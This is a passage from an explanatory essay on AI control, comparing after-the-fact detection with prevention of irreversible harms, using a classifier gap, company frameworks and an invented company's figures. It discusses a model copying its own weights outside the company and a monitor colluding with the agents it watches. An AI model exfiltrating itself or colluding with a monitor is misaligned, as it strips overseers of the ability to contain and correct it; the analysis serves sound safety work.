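Finding and repairing faults works as long as the repair comes before the harm. For eleven months, a gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers affected about 133 million exchanges with contractors who supplied human feedback. When Anthropic noticed, it had a Claude model review the records it had kept. The model flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. The review was still worth doing, though it would have come far too late to prevent an attack.

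If the company stops its agents at the first catch and can repair whatever happened before it, late detection limits the damage well. With *q* at 0.72, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q*, or about 0.4, harmful exchanges go undetected before the first catch. But catching a later exchange can't undo permanent damage from an earlier one, such as the deletion of the only copy of a hospital's records.

Companies recognise this distinction. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for dangers the company prepares for in advance. Anthropic wrote in April that monitoring after the fact was unsuitable for irreversible actions. It relied instead on measures that block such actions beforehand, and admitted that their effectiveness varied by danger.

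The clearest case is a model that copies its own weights to a computer outside the company. Staff can stop the original job, which now takes at most 35 seconds at OpenAI, but they cannot recall the copy. Anthropic argued in August that it would probably detect and contain such an escape before it led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz was not persuaded that the company could reliably prevent future escapes, and he rejected the idea that it could be expected to limit the harm afterward.

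The calculation is different when the monitor has to prevent harm, because it must be right the first time and has no reader to help it. At the invented company, a monitor that blocked everything it flagged would stop 90% of harmful exchanges before they took effect, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless ones a week. A 10% chance that the monitor was colluding would reduce the 90% to 81%. Ten attempts would no longer help the company, since each would be another chance to do permanent damage. Even with an honest monitor, the chance that at least one of the ten got through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

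People can read every action in a small enough class before it takes effect. If 200 of the company's 100,000 weekly exchanges contained an irreversible step, reading them would take 100 hours, or two to three full-time readers, and the agents would have to wait for an answer. This would apply Bostrom's arrangement to 0.2% of the work. The hard part is listing the irreversible actions, because an agent that can send messages can do permanent harm with an ordinary one, for instance by giving a file to a stranger who will keep it.
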